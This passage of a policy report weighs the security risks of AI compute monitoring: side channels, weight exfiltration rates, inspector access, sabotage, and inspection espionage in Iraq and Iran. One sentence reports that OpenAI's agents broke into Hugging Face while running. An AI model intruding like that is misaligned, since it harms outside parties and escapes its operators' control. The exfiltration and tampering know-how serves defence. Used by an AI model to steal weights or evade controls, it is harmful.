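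Inspectors could also use the chips' own readings. Kimpson cites a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98% accuracy this way across nine types of chip. But the owner controls the software that relays these readings and could falsify them. Accuracy in this research can also fall sharply when an operator disguises its training in a way that is new to the detector.

A spy can learn things from power readings that an inspector doesn't need to know. *Energon* (2025) measured the power draw of an Nvidia A40 chip running transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The traces differed visibly with the number of layers and attention heads, two basic features of a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite experiments in which researchers used physical side channels to recover the architecture and weights of AI models, and others in which they reconstructed users' text.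 Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR's resident evaluators, so it would presumably not want to release a power log that revealed it. Current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of measurement, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 security experts.

Both H200 studies and the *Energon* measurements look at individual chips. A meter for a whole building measures all the chips together, so it should reveal much less about any one model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training at that scale, but it used simulated readings because it had no real ones from a data center. It is still unknown whether the method works at a real site.

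Network traffic probably reveals more than power use does. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy while exchanging little data with the outside world. They also expect the chips to communicate in patterns that depend on how the developer has divided up the work. Those patterns would help inspectors confirm that training took place, but they could also reveal part of the developer's method to a rival.

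### Why proof is harder than spying

Usage data may still be too unreliable to prove anything. Heim and colleagues describe laboratory programs that used records of how hard each chip was working to tell apart jobs from ten types of AI model, with 95% accuracy. They give three reasons why this might not carry over to commercial data centers: the researchers mostly produced the data by running fairly standard jobs themselves, they used only a few hardware setups, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

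At the example site, a 5% error rate could make an honest owner look guilty. Suppose the owner spends exactly 300 million hours on training and 576 million on other work, and the program mislabels 5% of each. It will count 285 million hours of real training and 29 million hours of other work as training, for a total of 314 million. Inspectors could correct for this if they knew the true error rate. But they would have measured it on test jobs, and the owner's real jobs may be harder to classify. A dishonest owner could also hide some extra training within the margin of error.

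False alarms are another problem at this scale. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip at the example site produced them that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Since a frontier run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips triggered alarms together, but then they would miss smaller runs.

Newer training methods could make training harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work resembles serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning.

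Spying requires less certainty than verifying an agreement. A rival that wants to know roughly when a run began, or whether a model has grown, can use a guess that is right 95% of the time, but a government needs to be much surer before accusing another of a violation. An owner could therefore release enough data to expose its secrets and still fail to convince the rival that it complied with the agreement.

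### Combining and storing records

Daley argues that even a narrow report can become revealing when a rival combines it with power data, satellite images, hiring, publications and movements of equipment. Suppose the owner of the example site reports last year's training as a broad range. Satellite images show a new hall that should open in the autumn. The company is advertising for engineers who can train one model across several buildings, and its researchers have stopped publishing on a subject they used to cover every month. A rival could reasonably guess that a larger run will start in the autumn, use the new hall and rely on the method its researchers no longer write about. The reported range also gives the rival an upper limit on last year's largest run, which it can use to judge how big a jump to expect.

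A rival can also use subtraction to estimate a single site's figure that the owner tried to hide by reporting only combined totals. If the owner reports a total for five sites in one quarter and for six in the next, and the first five did about the same amount of work in both quarters, the difference is roughly the sixth site's total.

A rival with records from a whole country could learn more about military matters. Daley mentions how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work. Such disclosures worry governments more than developers, so a developer might agree to release a record that its government would want to keep secret.

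A rival can also store the records and analyze them later with better tools. In 2020, an owner asked to share once-a-second chip readings might have thought them too coarse to matter. By 2026, Rahman and Tajdari were using readings of that kind to detect training. But many secrets lose value over time. The date of a training run matters little once the model is on sale, though a network design or a military customer's identity may stay sensitive for years.

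Daley's warning is plausible, but apparently nobody has publicly tested how much a skilled team could reconstruct from a realistic set of compute records and public sources. Such a test would be fairly cheap, and developers could run it on their own old records before agreeing to release new ones.

### How to release less

An owner can reduce what its records reveal, but the records then usually provide less proof that it is complying. Daley worries that this could become a loop in which the owner restricts its data because it fears spying, the rival becomes less sure that the owner is complying, and the rival then demands more access than it originally wanted.

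Broad bands work best when the edge is the promised limit. "No more than 300 million training hours" answers the rival's question and reveals little else. But inspectors can't check a band very closely against other evidence. Suppose they examine the site's jobs and find 210 million hours of training. A declared band of 200 to 300 million fits that finding, but it would also fit if the owner had used another 90 million hours for training that the inspectors missed, enough for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

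Releasing compute records six months late would protect the owner's schedule, because a rival couldn't use them to follow a run in progress. But the first sign of a forbidden 90-day run would arrive three months after the run ended. Daley says a system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A two-week delay would leave time to respond to a 90-day run, but it would also reveal most of the schedule to the rival.

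Aggregation, or reporting one total for several sites, hides which of them does the training, so it protects the owner from an attacker who wants to pick the most important site. But inspectors can't compare the total with the chips and power of a single site, so they have to trust the owner's addition or check some sites separately. Aggregation also hides little when one site is much larger than the rest. If the owner adds its forty 1 MW sites to the 150 MW example site, a run that fills the large site will still stand out in the monthly figures.

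The owner could also answer the rival's question without handing over the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps and power sensors that would send their data to a trusted data center, much as in Harack and colleagues' scheme. This could weaken the proof less than the other methods do, because the analysis can use the finest records while the job log stays private. But both sides would have to trust the equipment, and much of it doesn't exist yet. The paper lists checking a cluster's traffic against its declared work as an unsolved problem, and warns that poorly restricted verification could itself expose sensitive information.

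A rival can learn a lot even from yes-or-no answers if it can ask enough questions. It could first ask whether the example site used more than 438 million hours for training, half of its capacity, and then halve the remaining range with each new question. After ten questions it would know the total to within a million hours. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

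Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and what they passed on. He notes that research on disclosing as little as possible has so far covered six limited tasks, which falls far short of protecting a country's compute records against a foreign intelligence service.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) builds on established security principles for private evaluators, such as data minimisation (collecting no more than the task requires) and access that ends on a set date. Collecting less protects the owner against any outsider. End dates are less useful against a rival state, because even after its inspectors leave, the owner can't verify that their government has deleted its copies. The owner should assume that the rival will keep whatever it receives, and that someone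 else may later steal it from the rival.

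## Could a visitor or a monitoring device be used to steal model weights or damage the cluster?

Compute records only describe what a cluster does. A visitor stands next to the machines, and a monitoring device may connect directly to them, so either could in principle help a rival take the model itself or stop it from running. This could happen in four ways:

- A person on site sees, hears or touches something that the visit was not about.
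- Someone misuses login credentials that the owner gave to an outsider.
- Equipment that an outsider brings or leaves behind does more than the owner agreed to.
- Attackers break into the computers of an honest outsider and take what they find.

How much the owner could lose in each case depends largely on how much data can leave the building.

### How long it takes to copy a model

If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte to store, the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, would transfer them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

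A thief may be able to send data out only through a hidden channel, such as a message encoded in the timing of ordinary network traffic. At 5 kilobits per second, one terabyte of model weights would take about 50 years to send, but a one-megabyte file of training code would take less than half an hour.

| Outgoing data rate | One-terabyte model | One-megabyte file of training code |
|---|---|---|
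| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 8 seconds |
| 5 kilobits per second | About 50 years | 27 minutes |
| 10 kilobytes a day | About 270,000 years | 100 days |

A limit on outgoing data protects weights far better than it protects methods. IAPS also considers weights unusually easy to defend. An algorithmic trick written in 200 characters would get through the 5-kilobit-per-second channel in a third of a second, and a visitor who saw it on a screen could take it without using the channel.

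Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply this idea in a first draft of what level 5 on RAND's scale might require. They put the systems that handle the most sensitive weights in a sealed part of the network and physically limit how much data can leave it. The weights should then stay inside even if other defences fail. Staff have to use encrypted storage for transfers above that limit. They concede that this design may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

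To make a theft take at least two years, by which time the model will probably be out of date, the owner would have to limit outgoing data to about 125 kilobits per second. A 500-word answer is roughly 3,000 bytes, so the whole site could send about five answers a second, which is too few for the example site to serve its customers. The owner could apply the limit to the halls where it trains and keeps unreleased models, but the halls that serve customers would need other protection.

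A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. A memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte. But filling it at 100 megabytes a second would take nearly three hours, and the card would have to stay connected throughout to a machine that could read the weights.

This makes methods more likely to be lost than weights, and losing them may also do more damage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen weights are useful immediately but give the thief only one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To use the method, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang probably lacks these, but a rival state with its own frontier developers has all three.

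### A person on site

A visitor can learn whatever staff leave in view or say within earshot. One employee has to be careless for a training method to leak this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 types of attack on training methods with help from 20 experts. Most come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, but six are new, including reading over someone's shoulder and coaxing an employee into talking about work. The experts worried most about spying through human contact.

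To steal weights in person, a visitor would have to get away from the escort, open a rack, connect something to a machine, and either find the weights unencrypted or break the encryption.

The level 5 draft is meant to prevent each of these. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including employees one clearance lower, needs a constant escort who holds the top clearance, and the site logs what they do. A foreign inspector would therefore never be alone, and an inspection team would keep at least two of the site's most trusted people busy for as long as it stayed. Entrances have two interlocking doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee. The protected area has no wireless devices, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping.

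Many data centers are much less strict. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same building. Technicians there swap servers constantly, and many are local contractors on short-term jobs. Shah and Feldman argue that a technician or a neighbouring tenant with regular access could get past door cards and cameras to plant a device or replace a part. They want Washington to act on this risk, and they give no example of such an attack on an AI developer, but they are probably right that many people already get close to the machines.

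An inspector who comes twice a year with an escort adds little risk at a site that strangers enter every week, but may be the largest remaining exception to the rule at a site that already keeps strangers out.

The owner also can't rely entirely on the chips to keep their contents secret from someone who can touch them. Many developers hope to use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. In 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access to a server could be enough to defeat this protection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its protected environment should stop an administrator from seeing a model's weights in memory, but it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that resist tampering, but warn that chip makers need years to develop such features.

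The same weakness gives inspectors a reason for doubt. If physical access can defeat the protected area, they can't simply trust the chip's reports about its own work, because the owner has access to the server all year, compared with perhaps a few supervised hours for a visitor.

### Login credentials given to an outsider

Someone who steals or misuses a login can reach whatever the account has access to, plus anything they can get to from there. The owner usually suffers a major loss only if the account has more access than its user needs, the extra login checks fail, and nobody notices the unusual activity.

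Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of giving private evaluators different kinds of access in a study for the British defence institute RUSI. They held three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. Their matrix covers seven categories of security risk. It also includes weaponisation (the use of a model to cause real-world harm), which they treat as an outcome. The table shows their ratings for access to compute infrastructure, the hardware and networks that a model runs on.

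| Risk | Rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Side channels |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Knowledge of the hardware and compute required |
| Model manipulation | Medium | Tampering with the software that serves the model |
| Bypassing safeguards | Low | Avoiding safety controls by attacking the systems beneath them |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Systems that someone has set up wrongly |
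| Credential compromise | High | Infrastructure logins are valuable targets |
| Access persistence (access that continues after it should have ended) | High | Hard to detect and revoke |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Using hijacked chips to run harmful tasks |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without this kind of access. Both high ratings concern logins, so on this view the owner should worry more about an account that is stolen or mistakenly left open than about what an honest evaluator sees.

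The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". Google, which has its own models to protect, funded the project, and people from frontier developers took part in the workshops. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but independent evaluators might have given different ones.

The low rating for capability reconstruction is surprising because the study's examples of that risk include Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Perhaps the experts thought an evaluator would see much less than Ding did.

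The matrix is also a poor guide to inspections by a rival state. The study covers private evaluators but not government regulators, and none of its seven categories is physical damage to the cluster.

Its recommended safeguards would still help against most outsiders. They include physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, searches for dormant accounts, and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Embedded evaluators need a login, but inspectors who only count chips don't, so an owner can avoid the problem altogether with those inspectors by not giving them one.

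An account that can only query a model still carries some risk of theft, because a developer can train a new model on the existing model's answers, a method called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by sending OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries.

A million answers of 500 words each take up about 3 gigabytes, one three-hundredth the size of the weights, and could pass through the 5-kilobit channel in eight weeks. An imitation trained on these answers would probably be worse than the original, but the owner would still need to limit the number of questions as well as the flow of data.

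### Equipment that an outsider brings or leaves

A device's access depends on where the owner lets inspectors attach it. A camera over a loading dock records crates and vehicles. A network tap between accelerators might capture parts of the model as the chips exchange them, so it is probably one of the most security-sensitive devices proposed.

A tap could leak the weights only if the owner missed the problem when examining the device, the encryption between the chips failed, and the device had a way to send out a terabyte. But a monitoring agreement might deliberately weaken the encryption and the limits on what the device can send out. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to encrypt what they send each other. A tap that can't decrypt the traffic can measure only its volume and timing. If inspectors need to know more, the owner has to give the device a key, and equipment that a rival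 may have helped design can then read some of the owner's most valuable data.

Sending the raw traffic to another building for analysis would create another way to steal the weights, because it would need a fast connection. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry the whole model out in 13 minutes. Designs that rely on a distant trusted data center have this drawback.

Analysing the traffic on site and sending out only a short report would be safer. If the device could send only 10 kilobytes a day, stealing the weights through it would take longer than a human lifetime. But a 200-character secret would use just 2% of one day's limit, so the owner would still have to worry about what the report contained.

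Outsiders can also tamper with equipment before installation, and IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems among the possible targets. An owner may never suspect a new cable, but it will suspect a monitoring device from a rival, and can open the device, test it and keep it away from everything it doesn't need to touch. A carefully hidden flaw in a complicated device is still hard to find, so a simple sensor would be easier to accept than a general-purpose computer.

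An inspector's laptop or phone is easier to deal with, because the owner can lend the inspector one of its own. But the inspector may then suspect that the borrowed device is spying on the inspection or showing false results. Cheap offline equipment, such as a paper checklist for counting chips, avoids these problems.

### An honest outsider whose own systems are breached

Attackers who break into an evaluator's computers can get notes, transcripts, test results and any logins that still work. This can happen only if the owner has already let something valuable leave its premises. If a developer with level 4 defences sends a file to an evaluator with level 2 defences, the evaluator's copy has only level 2 protection.

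METR's two incidents in 2026 appear to have done little harm, but Hurel and colleagues describe earlier cases, not all involving evaluators, in which organisations lost more. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, weights included, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Limiting traffic from Meta's data centers could not have prevented this, because Meta had already handed over the weights.

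In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the digital keys that a chatbot called Drift used to reach companies' customer records. The attackers copied large amounts of data and searched it for more passwords and keys. The companies had already given Drift access, so the attackers didn't have to break into each company separately.

An evaluator that runs a dangerous model on its own computers also has to stop the model from attacking anyone else. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI itself was running them. An evaluator with fewer security staff could have more trouble containing a similar model.

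One remedy is to keep the work off the evaluator's computers. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes secure rooms where auditors can work freely but can't bring in or take out paper or flash drives. (A SCIF is a room the US government has approved for handling secret intelligence.) A less strict version gives auditors locked-down laptops that may have no ports for copying files. The post argues that such rooms could easily be worth the cost in cities with many AI companies, but it leaves detailed cost estimates for later work.

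Secure rooms would prevent a repeat of the LLaMA leak, because auditors would never receive a copy of the weights. The rooms would do much less to protect methods, which auditors can remember after they leave.

An international inspectorate would have a harder problem, because it would probably need to keep records from every country it inspected, and many intelligence services would want to read them. A single break-in could expose several developers. The owner of the example site would therefore have good reason to ask what the inspectorate stores as well as what its inspectors see.

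### Sabotage from inside

As the visit by Harris and Harris's team suggests, a tour could help a saboteur even if the visitor never touches anything.

Someone on site could also cause damage directly. A cluster depends on electrical power, cooling and a management network, which staff use to start, stop and repair machines remotely. Without cooling, the machines soon overheat. Whoever controls one of these systems may be able to stop thousands of accelerators without access to the weights. According to Shah and Feldman, flaws in management and cooling systems are found routinely, and in a shared building some of them could let one tenant disrupt another's work.

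*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) lists states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to frontier data centers. A maintenance worker who knows the building and visits every day has a much better opportunity to do harm than an inspector. An inspector could do serious damage only if the owner allowed access to control equipment, the escort missed what happened, and the backup systems failed.

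An inspector who wants to know how many hours the chips spent on training doesn't need to touch any controls. Power readings are riskier if inspectors take them from the building's control system, because a badly designed connection might let someone send commands to that system. A separate sensor around a cable can measure the current but can't switch anything off, so it is safer for the owner, and the inspecting party may also trust it more.

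A state would probably hesitate to use its own inspectors as saboteurs. The owner would have their names and a log of their movements, and the state would lose its access as soon as anyone discovered the sabotage. The state would run less risk by passing what the inspectors learned to someone else, such as a contractor with a routine reason to be on site. So an owner can watch an inspector perfectly and still suffer an attack months later that the visit made easier.

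Damage to a model may be harder to notice than damage to a building. An attacker might alter training data or the software that serves a model, so that the model behaves badly only in certain situations.

Inspectors may also need to bring in files, for example a program that reruns part of a declared job. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until the site has screened it, but they acknowledge that current screening isn't good enough to catch malicious data from a sophisticated attacker. An owner could reduce the danger by running the inspectors' program on a few isolated machines and wiping them afterwards.

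Owners still have no finished standard for most of this. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency published in July, examines threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. The level 5 document is also a preliminary draft, and its developers hope AI companies can reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

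### What sealed data centers would mean for visitors

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a type of site where most of these attacks would be much harder. The site would run finished models but not train new ones, with level 5 protection as the goal. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, would control the flow of information. The software would stay fixed, and few people could enter.

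RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology. But it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

The design suggests that the best time for inspectors to visit is before the owner loads the model weights. They could then examine the empty building, the machines and the software. If the software stays fixed, later checks could be short. Frequent visits to the running machines would work against the restrictions that keep the site secure.

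Sealed halls might also make the example site's promise easier to check. If 66,000 of its 100,000 accelerators could only run finished models, the other 34,000 could provide at most 298 million hours a year, just under the promised limit of 300 million. Inspectors could then confirm that the site stayed within the limit without reading most of the job log.

But RAND designed these sites to keep thieves out, not to prove to a rival that the chips can't train models. The owner might still use the sealed chips' answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, so inspectors would have to monitor what left the halls. The owner would also need enough suitable work for 66,000 accelerators with limited outside connections, and most of its customers would probably want something less isolated.

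## Have inspections been used for spying before?

Inspections have been used for spying at least once. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used a United Nations inspection mission in Iraq to listen to Iraqi communications, and US officials later admitted part of this. Other well-known cases are weaker evidence that inspectors spy. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, of passing secrets to Israel but has not proved it. Spies and hackers have also targeted organisations that hold sensitive records for legitimate reasons.

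### The UN mission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

UNSCOM had broader rights than any earlier international inspectorate. Its inspectors could go to any site in Iraq, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could demand and keep documents, take photographs and samples, interview people, fly reconnaissance aircraft over the country and leave monitoring equipment behind.

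UNSCOM relied on governments for much of what it needed. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran it until 1997, writes in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that more than 30 governments gave it intelligence, though fewer than five did so regularly. American U-2 spy planes photographed sites for it, and Israeli specialists helped interpret the pictures because UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters of its own. Ekeus also thought governments could not judge their sources without hearing how useful their tips had been, so UNSCOM deliberately passed some information about Iraq back to them.

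In 1996 UNSCOM's inspectors began secretly recording Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons material from them. According to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the idea came from Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, who asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners. Ekeus approved the plan. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. The results came too late to help with that day's inspection, but UNSCOM learned a lot from them about Iraq's methods.

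In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic receivers that followed the frequencies the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, wanted to monitor and relayed the traffic to the agency by satellite. US officials said this spared inspectors the danger of carrying the equipment. Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the intelligence. UNSCOM now depended on the NSA for the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones, and only to Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The United States said it passed on everything relevant to the search for weapons. UNSCOM couldn't check this, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to show them the raw material.

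UNSCOM knew about the radio scanners but apparently not about a second operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the Washington Post on 2 March, relying on documents and unnamed US government employees. UNSCOM's network of monitoring cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the stations worked for US intelligence and hid antennas in them to intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

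These intercepts had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps, but American military planners did. US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and gone ahead because they thought discovery unlikely. They also wanted a source that didn't depend on a multinational body. The CIA told Duelfer about the antennas, Gellman's sources said, but nobody told Ekeus or Butler. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who disclosed very little about his "maintenance" trips, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel.

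### What officials admitted

Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999) reported the radio monitoring in the Boston Globe on 6 January, the same day as the Washington Post. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), Butler replied, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Within two days, US officials confirmed that they had monitored the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces through UNSCOM and had kept some of the results. They called the extra intelligence a bonus and said it had been of little use against the Iraqi government. The first newspaper reports, however, had said that the information helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

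Washington never confirmed the hidden antennas. In January a senior official had said that everyone the United States placed on UN teams worked for UNSCOM. After Gellman's article in March, spokesmen for the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA declined to repeat any categorical denial. A White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but said all of it was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

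Ekeus doubted Gellman's account at first, pointing out that the relay stations stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart. But in his 2002 chapter he wrote that there had been "some clumsy efforts" to use UNSCOM's listening arrangements for other purposes. He thought these efforts had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the spies nothing of value. He didn't say which efforts he meant, so the antenna story still rests mainly on Gellman's anonymous sources.

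### What the spying cost

Iraq ended the inspections before the newspaper reports appeared, so the reports were not the cause. It banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the UN withdrew its staff just before the December air strikes. But Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of espionage for years, and it had some evidence. By early 1998 at the latest, it had learned of the inspectors' cooperation with Israel by listening to their supposedly secure telephone calls and obtaining copies of their faxes.

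The reports of spying made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The panel also wanted monitoring to become, if anything, more intrusive. In December the Security Council created a successor to UNSCOM, but three of the council's five permanent members abstained and Iraq rejected the new body. By August 2002, weapons inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years. Joseph Cirincione, another contributor to the Carnegie volume, thinks UNSCOM lost the council's support because of the reported spying and its closeness to Washington. He also says the council was already badly divided, so spying was probably only one of the causes.

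Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors who might have cleared him. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators failed to find the weapons stockpiles that had been the main argument for war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that he obstructed the inspectors because he expected the United States to use their access to help overthrow him, which it was trying to do at the time. Another common explanation is that he wanted to keep his enemies guessing.

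UNSCOM's search gave him grounds for this fear. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that the Special Republican Guard protected the regime and also oversaw the hiding of weapons. Inspectors who studied how the guards hid weapons also learned how they communicated. UNSCOM's attempts to enter the guards' sites in March and June 1996 led to standoffs. Ekeus then promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns in return for access to all sites, but Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors.

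Coe and Vaynman's explanation is persuasive for the late 1990s. The inspectors still had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden real weapons programs earlier in the decade. They couldn't easily tell whether Iraq was now protecting weapons or its president, and Coe and Vaynman think this doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

The owner of the example site could face the same problem if the hall where it does frontier training also serves an intelligence agency. If the owner turned inspectors away from that hall, it might be hiding extra training or only the customer, and the rival would probably assume it was extra training.

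### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran's most modest complaint, that confidential IAEA reports reach the press, is plainly true. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, an Iranian ambassador objected to a Reuters story that drew on one such report. The story described Iran's plans for new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its underground plant at Natanz. The ambassador blamed the Agency for putting too much detail in its reports and for how it distributes them. But the Agency sends these reports to its member states, so any of their delegations could have leaked this one.

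The more serious accusations concern Israel, which began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. In July an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). Iran says it has documents that prove this, and Fair Observer reports that they supposedly also show Grossi passing on the locations and details of nuclear research. No public evidence so far seems to confirm the charge independently, and the IAEA doesn't appear to have answered it in detail.

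In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the first nuclear site Israel struck was a fuel plant known only to the IAEA. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his claim in *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025). Even if the IAEA was the only outsider Iran had told, Israel could have learned of the plant from a spy in Iran or from satellite images.

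Israel could also have stolen the information from the IAEA. Iran's intelligence minister has alleged that Israel spied on the Agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. As evidence, he offered photographs and personal details of Grossi that he said came from Israeli files. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* reports that nobody could independently verify Iran's claims about the files. But if the minister is right, Israel may not have needed Grossi's help, which weakens Iran's main accusation.

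Four days before the bombing began, Grossi made an accusation of his own, saying that Iran had secretly obtained and analyzed confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the Agency told its member states it had "conclusive evidence" of this. Iran called the whole report containing the charge highly objectionable. The Agency's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't settle this dispute either. If Grossi is right, an inspected state learned what its inspectors knew, which would help it hide things from them.

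Iran restricted access without waiting for proof of the alleged leaks. A day after the ceasefire, its parliament voted 221 to none to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and on 4 July Grossi said the inspection team had left, according to Iran International. Iran was also angry that Grossi had not condemned the attacks, so the alleged leaks were only one of its reasons. Newsday reported in February 2026 that Iran had since let inspectors visit almost all of its undamaged nuclear facilities at least once. But in June 2026 the United States was still asking the IAEA's board to demand an account of the bombed sites and of Iran's enriched uranium.

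### Theft from honest custodians

On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague, next door to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Russians had parked a hired car outside the building with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network and intercepting logins. The equipment was running when the Dutch stepped in, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. The Dutch say they prevented the break-in, and DutchNews.nl (2018) quotes an official as saying that the OPCW's security held. Nobody has shown that the Russians obtained any data.

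The four men also had train tickets to Switzerland for the following week and had researched a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW. An inspectorate that sends evidence to outside specialists has to worry about their security as well as its own. Dutch intelligence had noticed the team during routine counter-intelligence work, and information from a foreign partner helped it work out what the men were planning. A country with a weaker intelligence service might not have discovered the operation.

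In the other case, which involved no inspectors, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept a database in which chemical plants described their own weaknesses. It held the types and amounts of dangerous chemicals, the location of security features, the kinds of alarms and barriers, and the names and birth dates of people seeking access to restricted areas. These details would help an attacker plan an attack, and RAND's study of public maps found this kind of information scarce.

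In January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device attached to the database and returned several times over two days. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder might have reached, including the plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied data or got beyond the device. A careful intruder may leave no evidence, but CISA had also encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

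CISA (2024) notified the plants in a letter dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. It had no contact details for the people in the database, so it asked the plants to warn them. A data center owner who learned of a similar intrusion only after five months might have missed the chance to move guards and change locks in the meantime.

### How often do secrets leak?

Most inspections cause no scandal. The IAEA and the OPCW together carry out well over a thousand inspections a year, and publicly proven cases of their inspectors passing secrets to a government seem to be very rare. (Treaties also have confidentiality rules, which may deserve some of the credit.)

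But known leaks are a minimum. A company may never find out how a rival copied its process. A government that benefits from a leak will keep quiet, and an inspectorate that discovers one may prefer to deal with it privately.

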